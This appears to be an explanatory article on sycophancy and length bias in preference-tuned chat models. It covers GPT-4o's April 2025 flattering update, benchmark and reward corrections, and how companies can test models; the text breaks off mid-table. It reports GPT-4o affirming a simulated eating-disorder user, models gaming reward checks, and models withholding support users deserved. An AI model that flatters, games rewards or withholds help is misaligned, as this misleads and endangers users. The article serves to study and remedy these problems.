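### GPT-4o's flattering update

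On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything, a problem that began with ratings from OpenAI's own customers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

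On the night of Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail.

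OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 points below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 above. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.13 lower overall (0.9 × −0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5). If only the weights change, to 60% and 40%, it scores 0.08 higher. By the formula from the theory section, with β at 0.05, tuning would then multiply the odds of the flattering answer by about 5.

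The thumbs signal comes from the person who receives the flattery, so the case is better evidence about user feedback than about paid comparisons.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Besides the thumbs signal, the update included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations. OpenAI had found that this memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. The company has not published a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery that signal caused.

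OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was new. In the first, OpenAI says it already uses this feedback to shape its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, took the second to mean that OpenAI had never added such a reward before. Lowe considers any use of thumbs-up data risky, because "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

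### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off". They worried mostly about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the favorable numbers priority over the testers' impressions.

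The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also please users in a short trial. A company that trained a model on Arena votes and then tested it on Arena would have the same problem.

Neither account gives figures for length or factual accuracy, so the case doesn't show that the update lengthened answers or reduced the model's knowledge. The good results in mathematics and coding suggest that the model kept those abilities. It did become less likely to disagree, and OpenAI reduced the flattery within hours by changing the model's instructions.

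OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions when using feedback, and to let users choose among several default personalities.

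### Other changes of tone

Complaints about tone don't always push models in the same direction. A month before the sycophantic update, OpenAI advertised "fewer emojis" in another update to GPT-4o. Willison reported that the updated model had just reached second place on Arena. Its rank shows that a model could do well on Arena while using fewer emojis, but not that voters wanted fewer, because OpenAI also listed improvements in coding and in following instructions.

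In August 2025, OpenAI moved the other way, announcing that it was making its new GPT-5 model warmer and friendlier after users complained that it felt too formal. A company that responds only to the latest complaints could alternate between a tone that people find cold and one that they find insincere.

Sycophancy was still common in late 2026, as the *FIGS* test described earlier found.

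## Testing the remedies

Testing a remedy for length bias can also show whether the bias affected accuracy. If researchers remove only the reward for length and the model becomes more accurate, the reward was lowering accuracy. If accuracy stays the same, the extra words may have wasted readers' time but probably didn't make the answers wrong.

### Correcting the benchmark

AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each of a model's answers with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much this score depends on length. When they told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its score against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. When they told it to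 be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information, its score fell to 22.9%.

Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

Here θ_m and θ_b are the general strengths of the model and the baseline. In the second term, d is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

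The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less and less. If φ is 1 and the models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 68% of the time, compared with 72% for two standard deviations and 73% for three. To get the corrected score, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions. Arena's style control works much the same way but uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval fits a separate φ for each.

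After the correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. Some of the remaining drop for concise answers may be fair, since a model that tries to be brief can leave out useful information.

The correction raised the scores of many models with short answers and lowered those of some with long ones:

| Model | Average answer (characters) | Original score | Corrected score |
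|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| Snorkel's Mistral, tuned with DPO, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |

The models that fell furthest in the ranking were mostly open, preference-tuned models. Dubois and colleagues think these models' developers may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If it is real, it suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than people do, as Saito and colleagues had found. Arena did not yet adjust its own ranking for length, so the corrected judge agreed better even with voters who liked long answers. But agreement with voters does not measure accuracy, and the study did not check the answers against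 an answer key.

The regression can also attribute losses to short length when poor quality caused them. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were about as long as the baseline's and did much better. This mostly useless set had an original score of 3.7% but a corrected score of 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

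### Correcting the reward

Correcting a benchmark doesn't change the model's answers. To do that, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model with two outputs, or "heads", one for quality (q) and one for length (l). The sum of the two predicts people's choices:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ((q_A + l_A) − (q_B + l_B))

Extra terms in the training objective push l to correlate as strongly as possible with the answer's length, and q not to correlate with it at all. RLHF then uses only q. In the worked example from the theory section, the long wrong answer scored 1.4, of which 0.8 came from length, and the short correct one scored 1.2, of which 0.2 came from length. If the split worked perfectly, q would be 0.6 for the wrong answer and 1.0 for the correct one, so RLHF would favor the correct answer.

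The split can also go wrong when better answers really are longer, because the training may assign some of their quality to the length head, which RLHF doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward models on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The table shows how often each reward model matched people's choices.

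| Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | Quality head alone |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Longer answer won | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Shorter answer won | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, and overall agreement barely dropped. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the quality head still chose the longer one more often than not. The longer answers may have had other qualities that the model had learned to reward, or some length bias may have remained.

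The researchers then ran RLHF on Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model. GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the models trained with the quality head to other tuned models with similar answer lengths. A simple length penalty helped too, but less. The next table compares accuracy for two tuned models whose answers averaged about 260 tokens.

| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary reward | Quality head alone |
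|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning (BBH) | 36.92 | 37.55 | 37.10 |
| Reading with counting (DROP) | 29.02 | 28.27 | 28.94 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 49.81 | 49.96 | 49.87 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 32.68 | 33.66 | 34.63 |

Ordinary RLHF had reduced the model's accuracy by almost nothing, so the remedy had little to restore. Chen and colleagues write that their models could do better at every length, but the ordinary RLHF model scored higher on two of these four tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about severe wordiness, because answers had grown only from 220 to 260 tokens.

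In a more direct test, Lamparth and colleagues applied a length correction developed by Fein and colleagues to the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had studied. Several people worked on both studies. The correction finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. For each of 807 school mathematics problems, a small model wrote 64 solutions and each reward model picked one. The table shows the correlation between score and length among solutions to the same problem, and how often the chosen solution was correct.

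| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.297 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 71.5% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 65.7% |

Removing the length bias improved accuracy only for DeBERTa, the one model with a strong bias on these problems. Length bias therefore caused some of its errors. But even after the correction, DeBERTa chose correctly only about half as often as the newer models, so most of its errors had other causes. This experiment used best-of-n selection, and a model trained on the corrected reward might behave differently.

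### Averaging the weights

Other remedies leave the reward alone and try to protect the skills a model already has. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a study that Harmon and colleagues drew on, mixed the weights of a model from before and after RLHF:

new weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

With α at 0.2, a weight that RLHF had moved from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.52. The averaging happens after training, so developers can try several values of α without retraining the model.

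Most of the experiments started from an instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model and used a form of RLHF that repeatedly trains the model on its own highest-scoring answers. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got worse. Performance on common-sense questions improved at first and then declined.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with early stopping, penalties for changing the weights and several other methods. All of them reduced the loss of ability but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. It also beat OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, mixing in original training text, on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much of that text as RLHF data. That text was still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, which may be why it prevented so little of the loss.

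Averaging only the lowest third of the model's layers improved both the reward and the older skills. The researchers suggest that these layers hold basic features, such as representations of words, that both kinds of task can use. They therefore developed a version with a separate α for each third of the model, and tested it on two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr family:

| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | After averaging | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | After averaging |
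|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval score | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading comprehension | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All the scores rose, mostly by small amounts. The table doesn't include the models' scores from before preference tuning, so it can't show how much of the lost performance returned. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss remains.

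The recovery suggests that RLHF had overwritten some skills, since averaging doesn't correct the reward model. But averaging also moves the model back toward its old style of answering, and a change in wording alone can affect reading and translation scores, as with InstructGPT. Measuring answer length on those tasks would help separate the two explanations.

### Choosing less harmful preference data

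Kim and colleagues tried to limit forgetting by choosing which preference pairs to train on. They gave each pair a risk score with three parts:

- **The difference in length** between the winning and losing answers.
- **The starting model's own preference**, measured as the difference in average log probability per token. A pair is risky if the starting model already strongly favors either answer.
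- **The overlap in vocabulary** with tests of general ability. In their experiments, training on pairs with high overlap taught the model less about people's preferences.

The case against uneven lengths comes from DPO's formula. DPO compares how much tuning has raised the log probability of the winning answer with how much it has raised that of the losing one. This lead splits into two parts:

lead = average change per token × difference in length + difference in change per token × average length

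Suppose tuning has raised the log probability of every token by 0.01 in both answers. If the winner is 300 tokens longer, its total log probability rises by 3 more than the loser's, even though the model has learned nothing that distinguishes the content of the two answers. The total size of the update also grows with the number of tokens, which may disturb the model's other skills.

The researchers sorted the pairs into fifths by each part of the score and found that the starting model's preference predicted forgetting better than length did. When they sorted by preference, benchmark scores fell by 0.08 points in the safest fifth and 3.48 in the riskiest, a wider range than when they sorted by length.

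They then ran DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest total risk. The table shows the average number of points lost on five benchmarks.

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Lowest-risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, helpfulness | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmlessness | 5.42 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, helpfulness | 2.31 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, harmlessness | 1.49 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

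Training on a random 5% of the data avoided between half and four-fifths of the loss, so much of the damage came from the amount of training. Careful selection helped further, most clearly in learning preferences. In all four cases, models trained on the selected pairs predicted people's choices slightly better than models trained on all the data, while models trained on random samples did worse.

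When tuned on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama's scores fell most on following precise instructions (80.6% to 70.7%) and school mathematics (84.9% to 76.3%). When tuned on the selected pairs, it scored 78.5% on instructions and 85.6% on mathematics.

Leaving the length difference out of the risk score increased forgetting, so pairs of answers with uneven lengths seem to cause some of it. But these results concern the lengths of answers in the training data, and don't show that wordy output made the model less capable. The measure of preference learning is also limited to whether the model gives the winning answer a higher probability, not whether people like what it writes.

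### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues found that a remedy for length can do more harm than the length itself. They ran RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using a recent Skywork reward model and the GRPO algorithm. From each answer's score they subtracted a penalty:

λ × number of tokens / 100

With λ at 8, an answer 100 tokens longer must score 8 points higher to break even. The researchers trained the model with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

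| Measure | Before RLHF | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. At its strongest, it also made the model wrong much more often on open questions, while multiple-choice accuracy held steady. The model's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before RLHF, so the penalty must have caused these changes.

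Most of the results at λ = 4 were too close to the noise to show a clear effect. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy was still wide, from 29% to 52%, but it was below the interval of 53% to 58% without the penalty.

Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as a shift from one bias to another, which they call "reward bias substitution". Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and phrases that express doubt make answers longer. A length penalty therefore encourages the model to drop those phrases, and training that had pushed the model toward longer answers now pushes it toward more confident ones.

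The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in calibration error came from the extra mistakes. Sounding more certain also doesn't by itself change the answer to a trivia question. The researchers did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or whether the penalized models refused more questions. They found no clear change in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it.

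The experiment covers one chat model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, so the model had little room to become wordy. A penalty might help more in a model whose answers would otherwise double in length. The form of the control may matter too, since Li and colleagues' relative version raised accuracy on one mathematics test. Park and colleagues did not measure how their regularizer for DPO affected accuracy.

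### Why a fixed test set isn't enough

Developers often test a corrected reward model by checking whether longer answers in a fixed set still score higher. A correction that passes this test may still fail during training, because training favors the chat model's highest-scoring answers, and those may combine length with other features in ways that the test answers don't.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their example, answers vary in length, true quality and one other superficial feature, such as confidence. The reward is the sum of the three, and the remedy removes length from it. If a feature has a correlation of c with length among the starting model's answers, removing length changes that feature's average after tuning by −c/β.

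The four cases below use the same reward model, the same remedy and the same test set, but different starting models.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of removing the reward for length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Quality rises |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises, but confidence also changes |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Quality falls slightly and confidence changes |
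| 0 | 0.5 | Quality falls |

The test results are identical in all four cases, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set. Adding more answers or more kinds of questions doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model.

An exception is when the test answers come from the starting model. Researchers can then weight each answer by exp(r/β), as in the theory section, to estimate what the tuned model will produce. The estimate requires enough examples of the answers that tuning will favor, and those may be rare before tuning.

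A correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025 fits a curve to reward scores by answer length and subtracts the curve from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to their five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, while a reward model in use compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the models switched from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. Accuracy on the school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four.

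Chen and colleagues also measured the correlation between their two-headed reward model's scores and length across answers to different prompts, so the model could still have given higher scores to longer answers to the same prompt.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference tuning. Many of the methods may work well, but none of the publications reported enough to show that the method had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, including two in the researchers' own tests. For another 12, the developers measured an improvement in the answers produced by tuning or selection but did not check enough other features for side effects. For the remaining 13, the developers did not measure the quality of those answers.

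### Replacing ratings with checks or written criteria

If human ratings cause the problem, developers could instead use verifiable rewards, which don't depend on a rater's taste. But the earlier training experiments showed that responses can still grow longer with these rewards, and that a model can learn to pass a weak check without becoming more correct.

Verifiable rewards also can't be used for much of what people ask chat models to do. A program can check that a summary has fewer than 100 words, but not that it includes the most important points. It can't easily judge a letter of condolence or advice about a job offer either.

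For such tasks, developers can write a list of grading criteria, called a rubric, and have an LLM judge mark each answer against it. For example, an answer about chest pain might earn points for telling the user when to call an ambulance and for asking about other symptoms. Unlike a simple vote, a rubric makes the reasons for a score explicit, and experts can correct it.

A rubric can still reward length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers grew longer during training on rubrics. Criteria for including something made up 90.2% of the rubric weight, and longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of them. Longer answers did not tend to meet more of the criteria for leaving something out.

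This could lower accuracy. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of nine useful facts and one point for making no false claims. A model that adds a paragraph with two more of the facts and its first false claim gains a point overall. Penalizing errors and irrelevant material more heavily would reduce that incentive, but the rubric's author has to anticipate the errors that matter.

Researchers could test whether rubrics work better than ratings by training copies of the same model on each, then comparing the copies' accuracy on open questions at similar answer lengths. The final judge should not use the training rubric, because a model that has learned to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers would still score well.

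### What a sound test must report

The most important comparison is between models tuned with and without the remedy, starting from the same instruction-tuned model and using several random seeds. Researchers should measure accuracy on open questions as well as multiple-choice ones, because the harm from the length penalty appeared only on open questions. If a remedy uses less data, they also need a control tuned on a random sample of the same size, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

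Lamparth and colleagues recommend several further measurements:

- **Side effects:** the length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers that the tuned model writes, or that the reward model selects from many attempts.
- **The spread of reward scores** before and after the correction. If the correction shrinks the scores, the remedy may seem to work only because it weakened the tuning.
- **Weaker versions of the remedy.** If one of them improves quality and the full version doesn't, the full version was too strong. If none does, the remedy may be removing something useful.
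- **At least two starting models** from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another.

The length-penalty experiment used only one starting model. Even a test that meets every condition can rule out side effects only in the features it measures. A model that passes on length, confidence and sycophancy might still have learned to add more headings or invent supporting details.

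## Choosing and configuring a model for use: what ratings leave out

A company that builds on a chat model usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can choose among models and decide how long and how warm the answers should be. Popularity matters for some of these choices, since people may keep using a chat app because they enjoy its answers. But someone who votes between two answers doesn't pay for the extra text and may never act on the advice. Goedecke argues in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* that judging isolated answers is unlike using a model for work. A programmer with a bug to fix will end up using whichever model helps fix it fastest.

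### What extra length costs

Developers charge for every token a model writes. Suppose a company needs a million answers, and the model could write each in 150 or 450 tokens. The table uses the standard prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, except for GPT-6 Luna, a small model whose price comes from an earlier version of OpenAI's list.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | A million 150-token answers | A million 450-token answers |
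|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $6,000 | $18,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $75 | $225 |

The choice of model affects the bill far more than the length of the answers does. Hidden working is also billed as output. If Astra wrote 1,000 tokens of working before each answer, tripling the visible answer would raise the total by only 26%, from $46,000 to $58,000. In a conversation, earlier answers also go back to the model as input with each new question. At Astra's ordinary input price of $8 per million tokens, the extra 300 tokens would add $2,400 for each follow-up question across a million conversations.

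Readers' time can cost much more than the tokens. The extra 300 tokens are about 225 words, which take nearly a minute to read at 240 words a minute. Over a million answers, that comes to about 15,600 hours, which would cost about $470,000 if the readers were employees paid $30 an hour. Astra's extra tokens would cost $12,000. Most people skim, but even if they read only a tenth of the extra words, their time would cost more than the tokens. The longer answer also takes three more seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second, though people can start reading before it finishes.

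Mistakes can also cost more than shorter answers save in tokens. With Astra, the shorter answer saves 1.2 cents. If each wrong answer leads to a $5 support call, a rise of 0.24 percentage points in the error rate would cancel the saving. A company therefore needs to know how brevity affects accuracy before it shortens answers to save money.

### How much of the text is unnecessary?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 models on 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough. Some were factual questions, such as which planet is the largest, and some asked for one line of code. Others were unclear messages, such as three dots, for which the best reply is a short request for clarification. The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt and counted how many more characters each model used. They then took each model's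 median excess for each kind of prompt and averaged the three medians.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score, with 23 extra characters. It belongs to the family behind the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, so tuning on ratings doesn't always lead to padding on simple questions. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87 extra characters, or about 15 words. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was weak (0.21).

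The same model can be brief on one task and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast typically added 1.5 characters to a line of code but 153.5 to a factual answer. A company that wants a concise model has to measure length on the kinds of prompts it uses. Borisov and colleagues chose questions that nearly any chat model can answer, so they didn't grade correctness. A good score on their test is no reason to choose GPT-3.5 Turbo for difficult work.

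### When brevity helps accuracy

Extra text can also introduce mistakes. In a 2024 study cited by Borisov and colleagues, Chiang and Lee gave models questions that already contained the answer. Models tuned with RLHF often did needless calculations, which sometimes led them to a wrong answer.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for this issue in ordinary benchmarks by giving 31 models 1,485 problems. On 115 of them (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion.

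Hakim then tested three small and four larger models on those 115 problems with three kinds of prompt. The brief prompt allowed, for example, 50 words for a mathematics problem or a letter and one sentence for a multiple-choice question.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

The prompt asking for brief answers cut the large models' median response from 197 tokens to 78. The large models then overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems. Hakim concludes that large models can solve these problems but go wrong by over-elaborating, and suggests that RLHF may have taught them to be so thorough, though the experiment didn't test this.

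The gain from brevity is probably smaller than it looks. Hakim chose these problems because the large models had done badly on them. Almost any new prompt would change some of their answers, and because so many were wrong to begin with, more would change from wrong to right than from right to wrong. A fourth prompt that changed the wording but not the length would have shown how much of the improvement came from brevity.

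Scoring may also explain some of it. The ordinary multiple-choice prompt didn't ask for a letter, while the brief one did, and the software marked a response wrong if it couldn't find a letter. Hakim checked 200 responses by hand and found that the software had read 98.5% of them correctly, but its errors could be more common among the problems that large models seemed to fail. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", and the brief prompt didn't reduce the large models' disadvantage, which rose from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this to reading questions needing some elaboration.

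Even at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of problems would raise the overall score by only about 2 points. The increase would be smaller if the brief prompt lowered scores on the other 92% of problems, where Hakim didn't test it. The models are also old, and the largest, Llama 3.1 405B, is from 2024.

### When brevity hurts

Both groups did worse when they had to give only the answer than when they could write a little working. These models mostly do their working in the visible text, so a strict length limit removes it. Reasoning models work through the problem separately, so a company can shorten their answers without shortening the working.

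Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, varied verbosity and reasoning effort separately in OpenAI's GPT-5 models. They used 46 questions from Korea's university entrance exam, prepared within two hours of its release so that no model could have trained on them. Changing the verbosity setting, which controls how detailed the visible answer is, made almost no difference to the score. Raising the reasoning effort from minimal to high increased the score from 38 correct answers (82.6%) to all 46, and used four to five times as many tokens.

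These results suggest that a company should shorten the explanation before it cuts the reasoning. But the exam asks only for a number or a multiple-choice answer, so a longer explanation was unlikely to raise the score. In advice or a report, the reader uses the text itself, and a short version can leave out something they need.

*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, shows how much content a shorter response can leave out. When the researchers told the AI to be as short as possible while still being persuasive, it wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. The number of factual or argumentative claims fell by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7, although the shorter text was denser, with about 3.0 claims per 100 words instead of 2.1.

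An accurate answer can also be badly incomplete. If a patient asks which medicines to avoid with a new prescription, a list without mistakes could still be dangerous if it leaves one out. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT models listed facts about various subjects. GPT-5.2 had the highest precision in the family, at 86%, but gave only 17% of the facts the researchers were looking for. Later models, such as GPT-5.5, gave many more of them with modestly lower precision. The models differ in more than length, so this comparison doesn't show what an instruction to be brief would do, but it is a reason to count omissions as well as errors when testing a model.

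Brevity is therefore safest for questions with one checkable answer, as long as the model can reason before answering, and riskier when a full answer needs several parts. A run-time instruction to be brief is easy to remove if it causes problems, unlike the length penalty in training that lowered trivia accuracy.

### Settings for length and personality

Developers now offer several ways to control length. OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a verbosity setting of low, medium or high, which affects the amount of detail but doesn't set a firm limit. A separate setting caps the number of output tokens but doesn't make the writing more concise. In Claude models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the cap covers both the thinking and the answer, and the response stops when it reaches the limit.

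Defaults change between versions, so an old instruction may have a different effect on a new model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise than earlier models and advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". Anthropic also describes its latest models as less verbose, with exceptions. Claude Opus 5 can write long answers, and lowering its effort setting, which mainly controls how much it thinks, doesn't reliably shorten them, so Anthropic recommends asking for conciseness directly. Claude Sonnet 5 gives shorter answers to simple questions than to open-ended ones. If its answers are too long, Anthropic suggests asking it to skip inessential context and showing it examples of the right length.

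A more specific instruction in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* tells the model to leave out details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and not to compress the writing into fragments and abbreviations. This should limit the loss of useful content, as long as the model can tell what the reader will do.

Developers can set the tone in the same way. OpenAI says that Astra can sound like a professional colleague or a more conversational assistant. Neither its GPT-6.2 guide nor Anthropic's Fable 5 guide gives figures for how these instructions affect accuracy. The effect is worth checking, because GPT-4o mini lost 11 points on trivia when Shi and colleagues told it to be warm. Telling models to put accuracy first can also go too far. In the *FIGS* test, most models given that instruction withheld support that users deserved.

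A style instruction can also change an answer's other perceived qualities. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, gave three models instructions such as "be concise" or "be friendly". An LLM judge then compared each answer with one written without the instruction. It judged the concise answers more expert in only 25.6% of comparisons and more helpful in only 23.2%.

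Asking for both concision and expertise didn't solve the problem. When Cho and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B, its answers seemed more expert than its ordinary ones 71% of the time, up from 28%, but more concise only 48% of the time, down from 81%. The judge was a small model that may itself rate longer answers as more expert, and the researchers didn't measure accuracy. Correct answers may impress a company's users less if they are brief.

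### Whose preferences?

The average vote on a public site may also be a poor guide to what a particular company's users like. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times. They ranked up to 20 models using each person's votes and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings but 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which means almost no correlation on average between the personal rankings and the overall one.

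Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that people's preferences differ greatly. However, each person entered only about 59 prompts on average, so each model appeared in about six of that person's contests, and chance has a large effect on so few votes. If a user had exactly average tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 points, six contests per model would leave each score with a chance error of roughly 140 points. The user's scores would then have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ranking. With 25 votes in total, the correlation would be about 0.4.

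The Elo result is therefore close to what we might see if everyone had the same tastes. The Bradley–Terry result is lower than random votes should produce, but that method gives extreme scores to a model that has won or lost all of its few contests. The researchers suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it may instead be more sensitive to noise. Simulating users with identical tastes and the same number of votes would help settle this.

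The votes also date from 2023, when the models differed more obviously in quality. The study has better evidence that people use chat models for different things. Some users asked about only a few topics, and others about many. A company whose customers ask mostly about tax forms has good reason to doubt a ranking based on everyone's questions, even if people's tastes are much the same.

### A test on real prompts

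A company can find out how much this matters to it with a few days' work:

1. Sample about 200 real prompts, with personal details removed, and add some rare ones for which a mistake would be serious.
2. Have each model answer them with the instructions and settings it would have in use.
3. Write down the correct answer to each prompt, or the points that a good answer must include, before reading the models' answers.
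4. Remove greetings, praise and formatting from the answers, but keep expressions of doubt, which are part of what an answer claims. Then have someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer grade it for errors and omissions.
5. Record the length, the waiting time and the cost, including any hidden working.
6. Show the original answers to a separate group of users and ask which they prefer.

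Suppose two models answer the same 200 prompts. Model A writes long, warm answers of about 450 tokens, and model B writes plain ones of about 150. B gets 178 prompts right (89%) and A gets 164 (82%), but users prefer A's answer on 120 of the 200. If the models were equally accurate, a gap in correctness this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

The next table divides the prompts by which model was right.

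| Which model was right | Prompts | Users preferred A |
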